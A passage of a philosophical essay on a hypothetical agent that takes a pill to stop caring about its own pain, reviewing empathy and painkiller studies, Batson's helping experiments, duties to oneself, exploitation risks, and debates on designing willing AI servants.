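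The sham painkiller reduced participants' own pain. At the end of the session, the placebo group remembered their painful shocks as 3.7 points worse than the painless ones, compared with 4.5 points in the control group. The difference was 0.57 standard deviations, which psychologists would call medium-sized.

The effects on helping were much smaller. The placebo group chose to help less often when a squeeze would spare their partner only one shock. The groups did not differ significantly when it would spare two or more, and they were almost identical when it would spare five. This pattern accounted for about 1% of the variation in people's choices. When they squeezed, the placebo group used about 2% less force, but this difference appeared in only one of two analyses.

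A partner who really was getting shocks would hardly have noticed. Squeezing harder than required didn't spare anyone extra shocks, and the groups didn't differ significantly in how often they fell short. Refusing to squeeze did matter, but there were 15 offers at each level, so someone who accepted every offer would spare her partner

15 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 225 shocks.

If she refused all 15 one-shock offers and accepted the rest, she would still spare 210 shocks. That is a cut of less than 7%, which is below the 12% threshold in the earlier example.

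Hartmann and colleagues suggest that people feel a strong moral urge to help when they can do a lot of good, and that a painkiller affects their willingness to help more when the stakes are low. If the altered nurse were affected similarly, it would still rush morphine to a patient with severe burns, but it might not bother to straighten the patient's pillow.

The researchers also asked participants to squeeze as hard as they could to win money for themselves. The groups squeezed equally hard, which suggests that the sham painkiller hadn't made people generally lazy. A single squeeze is weak evidence, though, because someone slightly less willing to make an effort 75 times may still manage it once.

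### Did they help less because they felt less?

If the shared-representation hypothesis explains the drop in helping, the placebo group should also have been less moved by their partner's pain. Hartmann and colleagues expected this but didn't find it. The placebo group rated the partner's pain, and how unpleasant it was to watch, only 0.04 to 0.15 standard deviations lower, and differences that small could easily be due to chance. Earlier experiments had found differences of 0.44 to 0.76.

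The earlier work could still be right, because an experiment with 45 people in each group would miss a true difference of 0.44 nearly half the time. But this failure to replicate leaves the drop in helping without its expected explanation.

The researchers then looked at differences between individuals, in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. Each extra point of relief from their own pain went with finding the partner's pain 0.37 points less unpleasant. Each extra point of unpleasantness went with helping on about 4% more of the trials. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect:

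0.37 × 0.04 ≈ 0.015

Each point of pain relief was associated with about 1.5 percentage points less helping through its link to weaker feelings for the partner. This indirect effect was statistically significant (p = 0.032). Hartmann and colleagues call this full mediation, meaning that little of the link between pain relief and helping remained once they accounted for feelings for the partner.

The overall link between pain relief and helping wasn't significant (p = 0.181), so there was little to explain. The link between pain relief and feeling less about a partner's pain could also come from how people use rating scales. Someone who gives low numbers to everything will seem to have had a lot of pain relief and to be unmoved by her partner's pain, even if the pill did nothing.

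The way the researchers chose their participants may have hidden part of the effect. They replaced people who didn't respond to the placebo but couldn't identify such people in the control group. In *To respond or not to respond*, Hartmann, Banwinkler and colleagues (2023) combined four placebo experiments and found that responders described themselves as more helpful than non-responders did. The placebo group may therefore have been slightly more helpful than the controls from the start, although the two groups had similar scores on personality questionnaires.

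### One numb hand

If people use their own hand's pain system to understand an injury to someone else's hand, numbing one hand should specifically affect how they understand injuries to that same hand in others. In a 2021 experiment, Hartmann and colleagues put gels containing no painkiller on both hands of 45 people, telling them that the gel on the right hand was an anaesthetic and the gel on the left was inactive. Participants then rated shocks to the right hand at 3.6 out of 8 and shocks to the left at 5.3, a very large difference.

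They also looked at photographs of everyday accidents to other people's hands. They rated injuries to right and left hands as equally painful and equally unpleasant to look at. The statistical analysis moderately to strongly supported the conclusion that the numb hand made no difference.

The gel might still have had a general effect. Hartmann and colleagues compared these ratings with those of 38 people who had seen the same pictures online without gel. The people with the gel found the pictures less unpleasant but judged the injuries just as painful. However, they also found pictures of uninjured hands less unpleasant, and lying in a scanner differs from sitting at home in many ways. The comparison is therefore more a reason to run a proper experiment than a finding.

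Hypnosis produced a clearer effect on the brain. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* describes an experiment in which an anaesthetist hypnotised 20 people to numb their right hands, 17 of whom provided usable data. Under hypnosis, participants could stand heat about 1.3 degrees higher before it hurt. Pictures of other people's hands in painful medical situations also produced weaker responses in the amygdala and the front of the insula. Responses to unrelated pictures shown only rarely didn't weaken, so participants weren't just drowsy.

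The researchers didn't ask participants how they felt about the people in the pictures or give them a chance to help anyone. A weaker response in the insula might mean that a person cares less, or only that she is less upset.

### Paracetamol

The commentary *Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy* describes an experiment in which students took either a placebo or 1,000 milligrams of the painkiller paracetamol (called acetaminophen in the United States), then heard short, loud blasts of noise. Those who took the drug found the noise less unpleasant. They also thought it would be less unpleasant for another student, and felt less distress and concern on that student's behalf.

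Acetaminophen's effect on empathy for pain looks like good support for the shared-representation hypothesis, but the drug may dull feelings in general. Mischkowski, Crocker and Way (2019) found in *A Social Analgesic?* that it also reduced people's empathy for others' happiness, which is hard to explain by a shared system for registering pain.

The effect on empathy for pain hasn't been easy to reproduce either. In *The Effect of Acetaminophen on Cognitive and Emotional Pain Empathy*, Vojcek, Robbins and colleagues (2025) gave 127 people either the same dose or a sugar placebo and showed them pictures of hands and feet in painful situations. Average ratings were lower with the drug, but not significantly. Men who took it thought the people in the pictures were in less pain, but women did not. The researchers looked for sex differences only in a further analysis, so this result needs replicating.

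If each dose made people slightly less caring for a few hours, frequent users might come to see themselves as less caring. Banwinkler, Rütgen and colleagues (2023), in *A pill as a quick solution*, surveyed 940 people, mostly young women, and found no relation between how often they took painkillers and how empathic or helpful they said they were. People who were readier to take a pill for minor pain reported slightly less concern for others and less helpfulness (correlations of −0.12 and −0.16). This may reflect the kind of person who takes pills readily rather than an effect of the drug, since actual use showed no such relation. The average participant took a painkiller about once a fortnight, so the survey provides little evidence about heavy users.

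### Does pain make people kinder?

If dulling pain reduces sympathy, causing pain might increase it. Xiao, Zhu and Luo (2015) tested this in *Experiencing Physical Pain Leads to More Sympathetic Moral Judgments*. Students held a hand in icy or warm water and then read about Heinz, a man who steals an overpriced drug to save his dying wife. In two experiments with about 250 students in total, those who had been in pain judged Heinz less harshly and rated themselves as more empathic.

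Whether the story described the wife as in great pain or in no pain made no significant difference. This counts against the idea that the students were matching her pain to their own. It is also debatable whether excusing the theft is more sympathetic, since it may show less sympathy for the druggist. Xiao and colleagues mention another experiment in which people in pain made fewer fair offers when proposing how to split money with someone else.

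In *The Different Effects of Firsthand Pain and Nonpain Electrical Stimulation*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 26 people a painful or painless shock to a finger about two seconds before showing them a picture of a hand. After a painful shock, participants found pictures of injured hands more unpleasant, and their brains responded more strongly to those pictures. The painful shock didn't have this effect when the hand was uninjured. But participants rated their own discomfort, which may make someone want to help the victim or just look away.

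Chronic pain, however, may make people less concerned about others. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* (Galli, Sebastianelli and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 people who had chronic pain after a spinal injury with 15 healthy people. The patients scored lower on empathic concern but about the same on personal distress. Patients with more unpleasant chronic pain reported less concern for others (a correlation of −0.62), though with only 15 patients, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.9. All the patients had both an injury and chronic pain, so the comparison with healthy people can't show which of the two mattered.

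If the altered agent ignores a bad back until the pain becomes permanent, the pain may distract it from its patients. The agent's indifference wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because a noise can distract a person who has no wish to stop it.

### Would a more comfortable society care less?

In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik asks whether people would stop caring about suffering if technology gradually removed it from their own lives. Many of the people he knows who work to reduce suffering have suffered badly themselves. At 15, he lost at least 30 pounds because an inflamed oesophagus made eating so painful, and he suspects he would be less focused on suffering if this hadn't happened.

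He also quotes research linking adversity to compassion. Greenberg and colleagues (2018) found that adults who reported a traumatic event in childhood were more empathic on average than those who didn't, and that more severe trauma went with greater empathy. These correlations can't show that trauma caused the greater empathy, since more empathic people may be more likely to remember an event as traumatic or to be willing to report it.

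Tomasik also gives counterexamples. Many of the altruists he knows in Switzerland and Berlin came to the cause through theoretical arguments and haven't suffered much. His own pain ended around 2008, and he says his empathy hasn't noticeably faded since. His case suggests that someone who has learnt how bad pain can be doesn't need to keep feeling it to go on caring, though he may not be the best judge of his own empathy.

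A society that abolished pain would lose this advantage after a generation. Its older members would remember pain, but its children would be more like people with congenital insensitivity to pain. Stories and films might teach them some of what they had missed. They would need this knowledge mainly to help animals and people the technology hadn't reached, since their neighbours wouldn't feel pain.

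The altered agent doesn't have this problem, because it still suffers and so is regularly reminded of what pain is like. If anything, it risks suffering too much to help others well. Tomasik finds that he can't think much about helping others when he feels unwell, and that he is often most productive when he is enjoying himself.

### When it is easy to leave

Studies that measure how upset people get can't show whether they care about the victim. People can relieve their own distress by leaving, but that can't satisfy empathic concern, the motive the pill is supposed not to affect.

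In 1981, the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues published an experiment that separates the desire to relieve another person's suffering from the desire to escape one's own distress at seeing it. Students watched a recording of an actress playing Elaine, a young woman who seemed to be receiving electric shocks and finding them very hard to bear. They thought the shocks were real and happening as they watched. After two of the ten rounds, the experimenter asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place. Some students knew that they could leave if they said no, while the others knew that they would have to watch the remaining rounds.

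Suppose that watching Elaine get the rest of the shocks would cause a student 6 units of distress, and taking them herself would cause her 4. If she cares only about her own suffering, she will leave if she can, because leaving would cause her no distress. If she has to stay, she will take Elaine's place, because 4 is less than 6. A student who cares enough about Elaine will take her place in both cases, because Elaine would still get the shocks if the student left.

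Batson's team varied how much concern the students felt by leading some to believe that Elaine shared their values and interests, and others that she didn't. The table shows how many of the 11 students in each of the four groups offered to take her place.

| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different from them | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar to them | 91% | 82% |

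Most students who saw Elaine as unlike them helped only if they couldn't get away from her suffering, while nearly all who saw her as like them helped even when they could leave. In a second experiment, Batson's team used a placebo to lead students to interpret their feelings as mainly distress or mainly concern. Again, the distressed students helped much less when they could leave.

A student who walked out could still remember Elaine later, so the concerned students may have helped because they wanted to avoid a guilty conscience. Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by telling people that a memory exercise would soon make them forget about a person in need. People who felt empathic concern still tended to offer help.

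Robert Cialdini and colleagues raised a more troubling objection in 1997, arguing that people help those they feel close to because they see something of themselves in the other person. If that is why students helped Elaine when she seemed similar to them, their concern for her was partly an extension of their concern for themselves, and the pill might weaken their concern for her too. Batson replied that people can feel concern for someone while knowing that she is a different person. A mother can comfort a child who is afraid of the dark without being afraid herself or confusing the child with herself.

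Batson's set-up would be a good test of the altered agent. The agent gives no weight to its own distress or to the shocks it would receive, so only Elaine's suffering counts. If it still cares about her, it will take her place whether or not it is free to leave. If it used to help only to relieve its own distress, it will now refuse in both conditions. When it has to stay, it will watch all ten rounds, upset but doing nothing about it. Anyone considering the pill therefore has reason to ask how often they help people they could easily avoid. A man who gives money only to beggars he can't get past may have little concern for others left after taking it.

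### Training people to care

The neuroscientists Olga Klimecki and Tania Singer have studied whether people can learn to respond to suffering with less distress. In a 2014 study, they and their colleagues first trained volunteers in empathy, which here meant sharing the feelings of people who were suffering. The volunteers then reported more negative feelings while watching videos of people in distress, and activity increased in the regions of the insula and cingulate cortex linked to empathy for pain.

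The same volunteers next trained in compassion, a feeling of warmth towards those who suffer and a wish for them to be well. Their negative feelings returned to about their starting level, and their positive feelings increased. The videos now produced more activity in a different set of brain regions, which researchers associate with reward and affiliation. A comparison group that practised memorising lists of places didn't show these changes.

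The shared-representation hypothesis may therefore describe only one way of responding to another person's pain. If people can also respond with warmth, which doesn't require them to feel any of the pain, dulling their own pain might leave much of their concern intact. Such warmth resembles the calm goodwill of Seneca's wise man.

In an earlier experiment by Susanne Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer, people who spent a day on compassion training later gave more help to strangers in a computer game than people who spent the day on memory training. Helping in a game requires little sacrifice, but the result suggests that compassion benefits others as well as making the helper feel better.

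These volunteers hadn't become indifferent to their own suffering, and they still found the videos upsetting. So the studies show that people can care more without becoming more distressed, but they don't show that people can care without any distress. The exercises may also rely on self-concern. Compassion training draws on a Buddhist practice that often begins with wishing oneself well and then extends that wish to a friend, a stranger and eventually everyone. The altered agent couldn't sincerely wish itself well, so although it could start with its daughter instead, it would probably do best to learn the practice before taking the pill.

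### An afternoon and a lifetime

Most of these experiments lasted no more than an afternoon, while the pill's effect is permanent. A nurse who takes a painkiller before her shift still has her habits, her training and colleagues who expect her to respond when patients call. If her kindness depends on feelings that the drug has dulled, those habits and expectations may keep her helping patients that day but may not be enough for the next twenty years.

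A slow decline would be hard to detect. If the pill reduced an agent's helpfulness by 1% a year, the total reduction would pass the 12% threshold in the thirteenth year. An experiment the size of Hartmann and colleagues' would almost certainly miss the first year's effect, because it has a good chance of detecting a simple difference between groups only if that difference is about 0.6 standard deviations or more. There is some evidence that opioids have lasting effects. *Endogenous opioid receptor system mediates costly altruism in the human brain* cites a finding that long-term users give lower ratings of other people's pain. But opioids affect much more than pain, and people who use them for years often have other problems.

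Over time, someone who notices that she has become less responsive could also start asking patients how they feel instead of relying on her own reactions. A volunteer who has taken a sham painkiller has no chance to learn this, because she doesn't know her responses might have changed.

The experiments also didn't test the change the pill would make. They reduced pain or its unpleasantness, but people still cared about whatever pain they had left. The pill would leave the pain just as unpleasant and stop the agent caring about it. If concern for others depends on how one's own pain feels, the altered agent should do better than the volunteers who took painkillers. If that concern depends on wanting one's own pain to stop, the agent could do much worse, and none of these experiments would have revealed it.

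A version of the pill that wore off after a year would be more informative. The agent could ask a colleague to record how it treated patients before and during that year. The colleague should especially note small favours such as straightening pillows, because in Hartmann and colleagues' study, people who took a sham painkiller helped less only when they could do very little good.

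## Would such an agent wrong itself or invite exploitation?

Under ordinary morality, people may accept almost any loss for someone else's sake, but some philosophers think there is something wrong with a person who always gives way to others. The altered nurse never asks for a painkiller, a break or a better shift for its own comfort, and its colleagues will probably notice.

### Servility

Thomas Hill's essay *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973) describes three people who always give way. The first, whom Hill calls the Uncle Tom, is a black man who steps aside for white men and doesn't complain when less qualified whites take his job, because he accepts that black people deserve less. The Self-Deprecator lets others take advantage of him because he thinks his failures have made him worthless. The Deferential Wife buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants and has sex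 whenever he is in the mood. She is glad to do it and believes serving her family is a woman's proper role.

Hill (2012), in *Self-respect reconsidered*, summarises his earlier view that such people don't appreciate their equal basic rights as human beings, either because they don't know they are equals or because they value that status too little. Giving way isn't servile in itself. A woman who moves to another city for her husband's career may still respect herself if she knows she could refuse and has a good reason to agree.

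The altered nurse doesn't have to be servile in this sense. It can know it is as entitled to a break as anyone else, and it can object when a doctor insults it because nobody should talk to a nurse like that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* distinguishes self-care, which promotes one's own interests, from self-respect, which concerns what is proper or dignified. The pill removes much of the motive for self-care but needn't affect self-respect.

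In practice, such an agent might wrong itself. Aching feet often lead someone to check whether she is getting more than her share of night shifts. Many rights also exist mainly to protect people from suffering, so an agent that doesn't care about its own suffering may see little point in having them. Hill would not object if the agent gave up its break because a patient needed help, but giving it up because it couldn't see why its own rights were worth anything would be the second kind of failure he describes.

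### Losing oneself

Hampton's *Selflessness and the Loss of Self* (1993) begins with a woman she calls Terry, who was pregnant with twins while looking after two unruly boys aged three and five. Her husband worked long hours at a law firm, so she did nearly all the childcare and housework. By the end of the first trimester she looked exhausted. One twin died in the fourth month, and the other was born at six months with serious medical problems. Hampton told a friend that she blamed the husband for not helping. A week later the friend rang to defend him, saying that it was a good marriage and that women like Terry accepted that they should do most of the work at home.

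Hampton uses the story to question whether sacrificing one's own interests for others is always admirable. She thinks a moral person needs a sense of her own worth, an idea of what she needs to flourish, and plans and preferences of her own. Someone without these can't properly decide to give anything up, because she barely considers her own interests. Her sacrifices can also harm the people she is trying to help, as Hampton feared Terry's exhaustion had.

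The altered agent still has plans of its own, such as finishing a book, so it hasn't lost itself completely. But it has stopped looking after its need for relief from severe pain, which nearly every human being shares. If it judges its pain to be bad, it can at least tell a doctor what it needs. If it thinks its pain doesn't matter, it is closer to Terry as her friend described her, because it won't recognise that anything is missing.

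### Can people owe themselves anything?

Saying that the agent *wrongs* itself is a stronger criticism than saying it neglects itself, because it implies that the agent owes itself something. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant argued that people have duties to themselves and that without these there would be no duties at all, since other people's claims can bind me only through a law my own reason imposes on me. He counted servility as a violation of such a duty and said that a man who makes himself a worm can't complain when people step on him.

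Kant's duties to oneself mostly concern dignity, not comfort. On his view, the nurse should stand up to a bullying surgeon but has no direct duty to take morphine. He thought people have an indirect duty to look after their own happiness because misery tempts them to neglect their other duties, but pain wouldn't tempt the altered agent in this way. Some later philosophers base duties to oneself partly on our susceptibility to pain, and on their view the nurse would have a duty to take the morphine.

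The philosopher Marcus Singer argued in 1959 that duties to oneself are impossible:

1. If A has a duty to B, then B has a right against A.
2. If B has a right against A, B can give it up and release A from the duty.
3. Nobody can release himself from a duty.

If I owe you five dollars, you can cancel the debt. If I owed *myself* five dollars, I could cancel it whenever I liked, so I wouldn't really be bound to pay. Singer thought when people say they owe it to themselves to take a holiday, they just mean they have every right to take one and would be foolish not to.

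Many Kantians reply that there are some duties no one can waive. Your neighbours can't release you from the duty to care about them, because they can't stop mattering at will, and you can't release yourself from the duty to care about yourself for the same reason. Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, objects that a duty nobody can demand or enforce is more like moral advice. He instead rejects Singer's third premise, arguing that someone who can release herself from a duty is still bound by it until she does. For example, a student who can drop a course whenever she likes is still obliged to turn up until she signs the form.

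This preserves duties to oneself but makes them easy to escape. The altered agent could presumably release itself from any duty to treat its burn. Some philosophers add that a release counts only if the person is thinking clearly, so a diabetic who eats cake in a moment of weakness may still have wronged herself. The altered agent largely meets this condition, since it isn't weak-willed and knows exactly how much the burn hurts.

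In *Wronging Oneself*, Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt (2024) defend a more useful test, on which people wrong themselves when they do to themselves what would wrong another person even with that person's consent. If a burnt man tells a doctor to treat a child first, she doesn't wrong him by making him wait an hour. But if he agrees to suffer 1,000 units of pain to spare a stranger a 1-unit headache, a doctor who arranged this would seem to wrong him despite his consent. Muñoz suggests that some duties, such as the duty not to torture people for fun, may be too important for anyone to waive for trivial reasons, though he admits he has no theory of why.

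If this is right, the altered agent can skip a painkiller to save time for its patients without wronging itself, but it does wrong itself when it accepts great suffering for very little benefit.

The earlier agent might also wrong its later self by taking the pill. Paul Schofield argues that people owe duties to their future selves, who could justifiably demand better treatment. A heavy smoker's future self, for example, could demand that she smoke less. On his view, she can't waive that demand now because she can't yet occupy her future self's point of view. The altered agent won't make such a demand about its burns, but it could still be entitled to make one. Otherwise people could escape their duties to their future selves by making sure those selves would never complain.

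### Sacrifice without a struggle

If a sacrifice is a loss of well-being for someone else's sake, the altered agent makes many sacrifices, because its burns are as unpleasant as anyone's. If a person's good consists of getting whatever she wants most, the agent makes none. But on that view, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends may not be making a sacrifice either, since saving them is what he most wants at that moment.

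It is harder to say how much credit the agent deserves. Suppose two nurses each hold a scalding pot for ten seconds to keep it from falling on a child, and both get the same burns. One is desperate to let go. The other no longer cares about its own suffering and isn't desperate, so Adam Smith would have hesitated to call it brave. But Aristotle ranked a temperate person, who has no wish to overindulge, above a self-controlled person, who has to fight the wish. Most people would likewise prefer a friend who never thinks of stealing from them to one who is often tempted and always resists.

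Philippa Foot's *Virtues and Vices* (1978) helps explain why these judgments differ. When a poor man returns a lost purse, his poverty makes honesty harder and his act more impressive. But if a man finds honesty hard because he enjoys cheating people, the difficulty only shows a flaw in his character. Wanting to let go of a scalding pot isn't a character flaw, so an agent is no more virtuous for lacking that wish.

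In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that the brave man minds wounds and death but faces them anyway. The better his life is, the more it pains him to risk it. Aristotle thought that someone who feared nothing would be mad or insensitive to pain.

The altered agent may still deserve credit for its original choice. A woman who sets up a standing order to give away a third of her salary doesn't struggle with the decision every month, but her later donations are still generous. Similarly, an agent that took the pill to help others, knowing it would suffer more, accepted its later burns in advance. An agent that had been indifferent from birth wouldn't deserve this kind of credit.

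Susan Wolf's *Moral Saints* (1982) questions whether anyone should want to be as morally good as possible. Her "loving saint" is happy when others are happy and gladly gives up his own interests. Her "rational saint" wants what other people want but gives it up out of duty, and feels the loss. Wolf finds both unattractive because neither has time for pursuits such as reading Victorian novels or playing the oboe. She also suspects that the loving saint, who gives these things up without regret, doesn't see what is good about them.

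Like Wolf's loving saint, the altered agent doesn't regret sacrificing its own comfort, but it doesn't share the saint's happiness. It could keep playing the oboe, because the pill removes only its concern about its own suffering, though it might practise until its lips bled. Wolf's suspicion that the loving saint is blind to something applies most clearly to an agent that believes its own suffering doesn't matter.

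### What other people learn

Suppose a ward manager has to fill an unpleasant shift. Most nurses grumble if they get it twice in a row, and go to the union after a third time. The altered nurse does neither, so even a manager who isn't cruel might keep choosing it just to avoid complaints.

The nurse would object if the shift left its patients without enough care. It wouldn't object to a freezing room or a colleague who shouts at it, as long as it could still do its job. So people will find it easier to hurt the nurse than to waste its time. They may not even have to hide what they are doing. If a surgeon would be slightly happier not to do a painful task himself, and nobody else needs the nurse, he can tell it so and it will do the task for him.

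The nurse's indifference to its own suffering can also harm others, because complaints protect people besides those who make them. Suppose a faulty steriliser burns whoever opens it. An ordinary nurse reports it because it hurt her, and this protects everyone else who uses it. The altered nurse doesn't care about its own burn, so it has to think of the next user to have a reason to report the fault. If the nurse is busy and doesn't think of that person, they get burnt too.

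Fear of complaints also restrains people who don't know in advance who will complain. Suppose a surgeon gains 3 units of convenience whenever he bullies a nurse into doing his unpleasant work. Ordinary nurses report him half the time, and each report sets him back 10 units. If a fraction f of the nurses have taken the pill and never report him, his average loss from bullying a nurse is

0.5 × 10 × (1 − f) = 5 × (1 − f).

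When no nurse has taken the pill, a would-be bully expects to lose 5 units to gain 3, so he doesn't bully anyone. Once more than 40% have taken it, he expects to lose less than 3, so he starts bullying nurses, including those who haven't taken it. The numbers are invented, but the same thing could happen wherever enough people stop objecting.

If the surgeon can tell which nurses have taken the pill, he will bully only them, and the others may be safer for a while. But managers will start to compare the others with a colleague who worked six nights in a row without complaining. A hospital might prefer to hire nurses who have taken the pill, which would pressure other applicants to take it too.

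An altered agent that foresaw all this would have good reason to complain for other people's sake. It could make it a rule to report anything an ordinary nurse would report, and it could follow that rule because it remembers what it used to mind. It might even make an excellent whistleblower, since it wouldn't fear the misery of retaliation. But people who know about the pill may not take its complaints about its own treatment seriously, so it would have to explain that it was objecting to what the surgeon does to nurses in general.

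### Servants who want to serve

Philosophers have debated a similar trait in artificial beings designed to serve people willingly. In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen defends creating such beings even if they are persons with the same moral status as humans. He imagines a machine, the Person-o-Matic, that makes people to order. It doesn't seem wrong to make an ordinary person with it, or one with an unusual love of mathematics, or one who takes great pleasure in making others happy. Petersen thinks it is then hard to explain what would be wrong with making someone who loves doing laundry.

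One objection is that the laundry-lover wouldn't be free. Petersen replies that evolution gave humans their strongest desires without asking them, and that the laundry-lover could reflect on its desires just as humans do. Washing clothes is also its own goal as well as ours, so it isn't a mere tool. Another objection is that people who get used to willing servants will expect the same from everyone. Petersen points out that people know some of their neighbours like haggis without assuming everyone does, and he suggests that education could deal with any remaining confusion. He admits that the idea still sometimes feels "ethically fishy" to him.

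His defence doesn't apply to the altered agent, because his servants enjoy their work. He says it would be wrong to design someone to have a predictably miserable life. The altered nurse dislikes its burns as much as ever, so the surgeon who exploits it is learning that some people who are suffering won't object, rather than that people have different tastes.

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, think that even happy servants can be objectionable. They discuss a talking cow from one of Douglas Adams's novels that wants to be eaten. They also imagine Robo-Jeeves, a butler who would gladly make himself miserable forever to give his owner slightly more joy. These beings matter as much as the people they serve but don't recognize this. Schwitzgebel and Garza blame the designers and propose building any AI with human-like moral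 status to appreciate its own value.

They think self-sacrifice is admirable when the goal is plausibly worth what the person gives up. By this standard, the altered agent acts well when it burns its hands to protect a child from serious burns, but it is equally willing to act badly by accepting agony to spare someone a mild headache.

*Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) argues that self-respect is good in itself. If you saw a train full of passengers in a mirror and thought they all deserved respect, it would be strange to change your mind about one of them on realising that it was you. The nurse that puts the morphine back after reading its own name on the chart does something similar, but if it still judges its pain to be bad, it has lost the motive to relieve that pain, not its self-respect. Schwitzgebel also wants artificial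 persons to be willing to resist oppression, so that people can't abuse them with impunity. The altered agent could meet this requirement only by resisting for the sake of others.

Schwitzgebel and Garza also care about where a self-sacrificing desire comes from. They compare two conscious space probes that happily dive into the Sun to collect scientific data. Engineers designed one to want this from the moment it was created. The other grew up, went to school, considered other ways of living and eventually chose the mission. Even if the probes are psychologically identical apart from their memories, the second has more ownership of its choice. An agent that took the pill after years of thought is more like the second probe. One that took it because a hospital wouldn't otherwise hire it has a weaker claim to have chosen freely.

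*Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) argues that designing willing servants impairs their autonomy even if they are joyful, free to leave and never asked to do anything immoral, mainly because all their desires derive from someone else's. A robot servant, for example, wants to vacuum only because a human wants a clean room. Bales compares such a servant to Hill's Deferential Wife, though even she has some independent desires. He also argues that creating the servant shows disrespect for its agency, because its makers direct that agency toward fulfilling their own wishes.

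This describes Robo-Jeeves better than the altered agent, which wants to relieve suffering, not to obey. If a patient told the altered agent to polish his shoes while someone in the next bed was screaming, it would refuse. But Bales adds in a note that beings created only to promote the good would be "mere hammers in the hands of morality", and he thinks this would impair their autonomy too. The altered agent would come close to this if it did nothing except minimise other people's suffering, but not if it also wanted to finish its book. Unlike the beings Bales describes, it might also have chosen to become this way.

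### Do others still have to help?

Suppose a colleague sees the nurse's burnt hand and knows that the nurse doesn't care about its own suffering. According to an old legal maxim, which Kant also used, nobody wrongs a willing person. The colleague might conclude that she has no duty to do anything.

But being indifferent to its pain doesn't mean the nurse consents to being left in pain. It hasn't refused morphine and probably hasn't thought about it. If it refused because the drug would make it too drowsy to look after its patients, the person treating it should normally respect that decision. If it simply didn't care whether it got the drug, she could give it morphine without going against anything it wanted.

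Others may wrong an agent even when it really consents. Luke Davies discusses Melissa Fahmy's proposal that when people have a duty to themselves not to do something, they can't consent to someone else doing it to them. Davies thinks they can consent, but that others might still wrong them by going ahead. This seems to describe the surgeon who accepts the nurse's offer to do his painful work well, because he is taking advantage of the nurse even though it gave him permission.

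If the nurse's pain is bad even though the nurse doesn't want relief, the colleague also has the same kind of reason to relieve it as to relieve anyone else's. Someone who thinks only the wish for relief matters will see less reason to help.

The disagreement matters most when there isn't enough medicine. If the ward has one dose left, the nurse will tell its colleague to give that dose to a patient with a mild headache, even though the nurse's own hand hurts. The colleague doesn't have to agree, since the medicine belongs to the hospital and her reasons for relieving pain don't depend on how much the nurse cares about its own. If they did, an employer could make a painful job count as harmless by giving the workers the pill first. She should ask the nurse how much its hand hurts and take that pain into account even if the nurse doesn't mind it.

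## If the altered agent approves of itself, does that show the change was good?

Suppose the colleague who treats the nurse's hand asks whether the nurse regrets taking the pill. The nurse thinks about the question for an evening. It remembers how much it used to mind being hurt, and it knows how much its burn hurts now. The next day it says that it has no regrets and would take the pill again, which is a reflective endorsement of the change.

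The colleague could treat this answer as authorization, like a judge's signature, or as evidence, like a witness's statement. A judge's signature makes an order binding even if the order is unwise, while the value of a witness's statement depends on how likely the witness was to notice the truth. Philosophers who give endorsement a central role in ethics mostly treat it as something like authorization.

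### Hume's test

David Hume thought that morality rests on feelings of approval and disapproval, so he couldn't defend it by comparing those feelings with independent moral facts. Instead, he traced them to sympathy with other people, and argued that the moral sense gains "new force" when people use it to judge its own origins and approve of them. He thought this gave his theory an advantage over those that treat the moral sense as a basic instinct, because people can admire sympathy.

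In her Tanner lectures, *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard finds a general test in this passage. A faculty's verdicts have authority if its verdict on itself is favourable. On her reading of Hume, the moral sense passes this test but the understanding fails, because the longer people reason about whether reasoning leads to truth, the less confident they become in any of their conclusions.

The test may seem too easy to pass. Korsgaard thinks Hume got the idea for it from Francis Hutcheson, who had considered a similar objection. People approve of a moral sense that favours benevolence and would deplore one that favoured malice. But if they use the benevolent sense to make this comparison, the result is trivial, and people with a malicious sense would presumably approve of theirs just as much. Hutcheson replied that people have to judge a moral sense from some point of view and have only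 three: the moral sense itself, benevolence towards others, and self-interest, so nobody can set all three aside and still ask whether something is good.

This makes the test harder to pass, because people can object to morality on grounds of self-interest. Hume later tried to meet that objection by arguing that virtue makes people happy, since fulfilling benevolent desires is as satisfying as fulfilling other desires, and benevolent desires are also pleasant to have. Korsgaard says that if morality is acceptable both by its own standards and by those of self-interest, no intelligible challenge to it remains.

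The altered agent approves of itself more easily than it should, because it has lost the part of self-interest that would have made it complain about the burns. It could still complain that the pill has left it less time to finish its book. Similarly, a company could get a clean report by dismissing one of its three auditors shortly before an audit.

Hume probably wouldn't have approved of the agent. According to Korsgaard, he thought we judge people's characters by sympathising with them and the people around them, so the virtues include qualities that are useful or agreeable to the person who has them. Someone who sympathised with the nurse would want it to take a painkiller. Hume was proud that virtue, as he described it, did not demand "useless austerities and rigours, suffering and self-denial".

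### Obligations from endorsement

Korsgaard doesn't think it is enough to approve of one's moral feelings in general. She imagines a lawyer who accepts Hume's theory and could do something unjust that would be useful in every way and that nobody would discover. The lawyer disapproves of the act, but she knows that her disapproval comes from a general rule about what usually does harm, so she wonders why she should act on it this time. Korsgaard replies that the lawyer should ask the same question about every motive, including her wish to be useful.

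Korsgaard believes that people, unlike other animals, can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. If the desire survives this scrutiny, they have a reason to act. To judge a desire, a person needs a principle that expresses who she takes herself to be, which might be a mother, a psychiatrist or a member of a religion. Korsgaard calls this self-conception a *practical identity*, and thinks that a person's obligations come from what it forbids. Someone who values herself as a psychiatrist can't gossip about her patients without betraying that identity. On this view, endorsement creates obligations rather than revealing ones that already existed.

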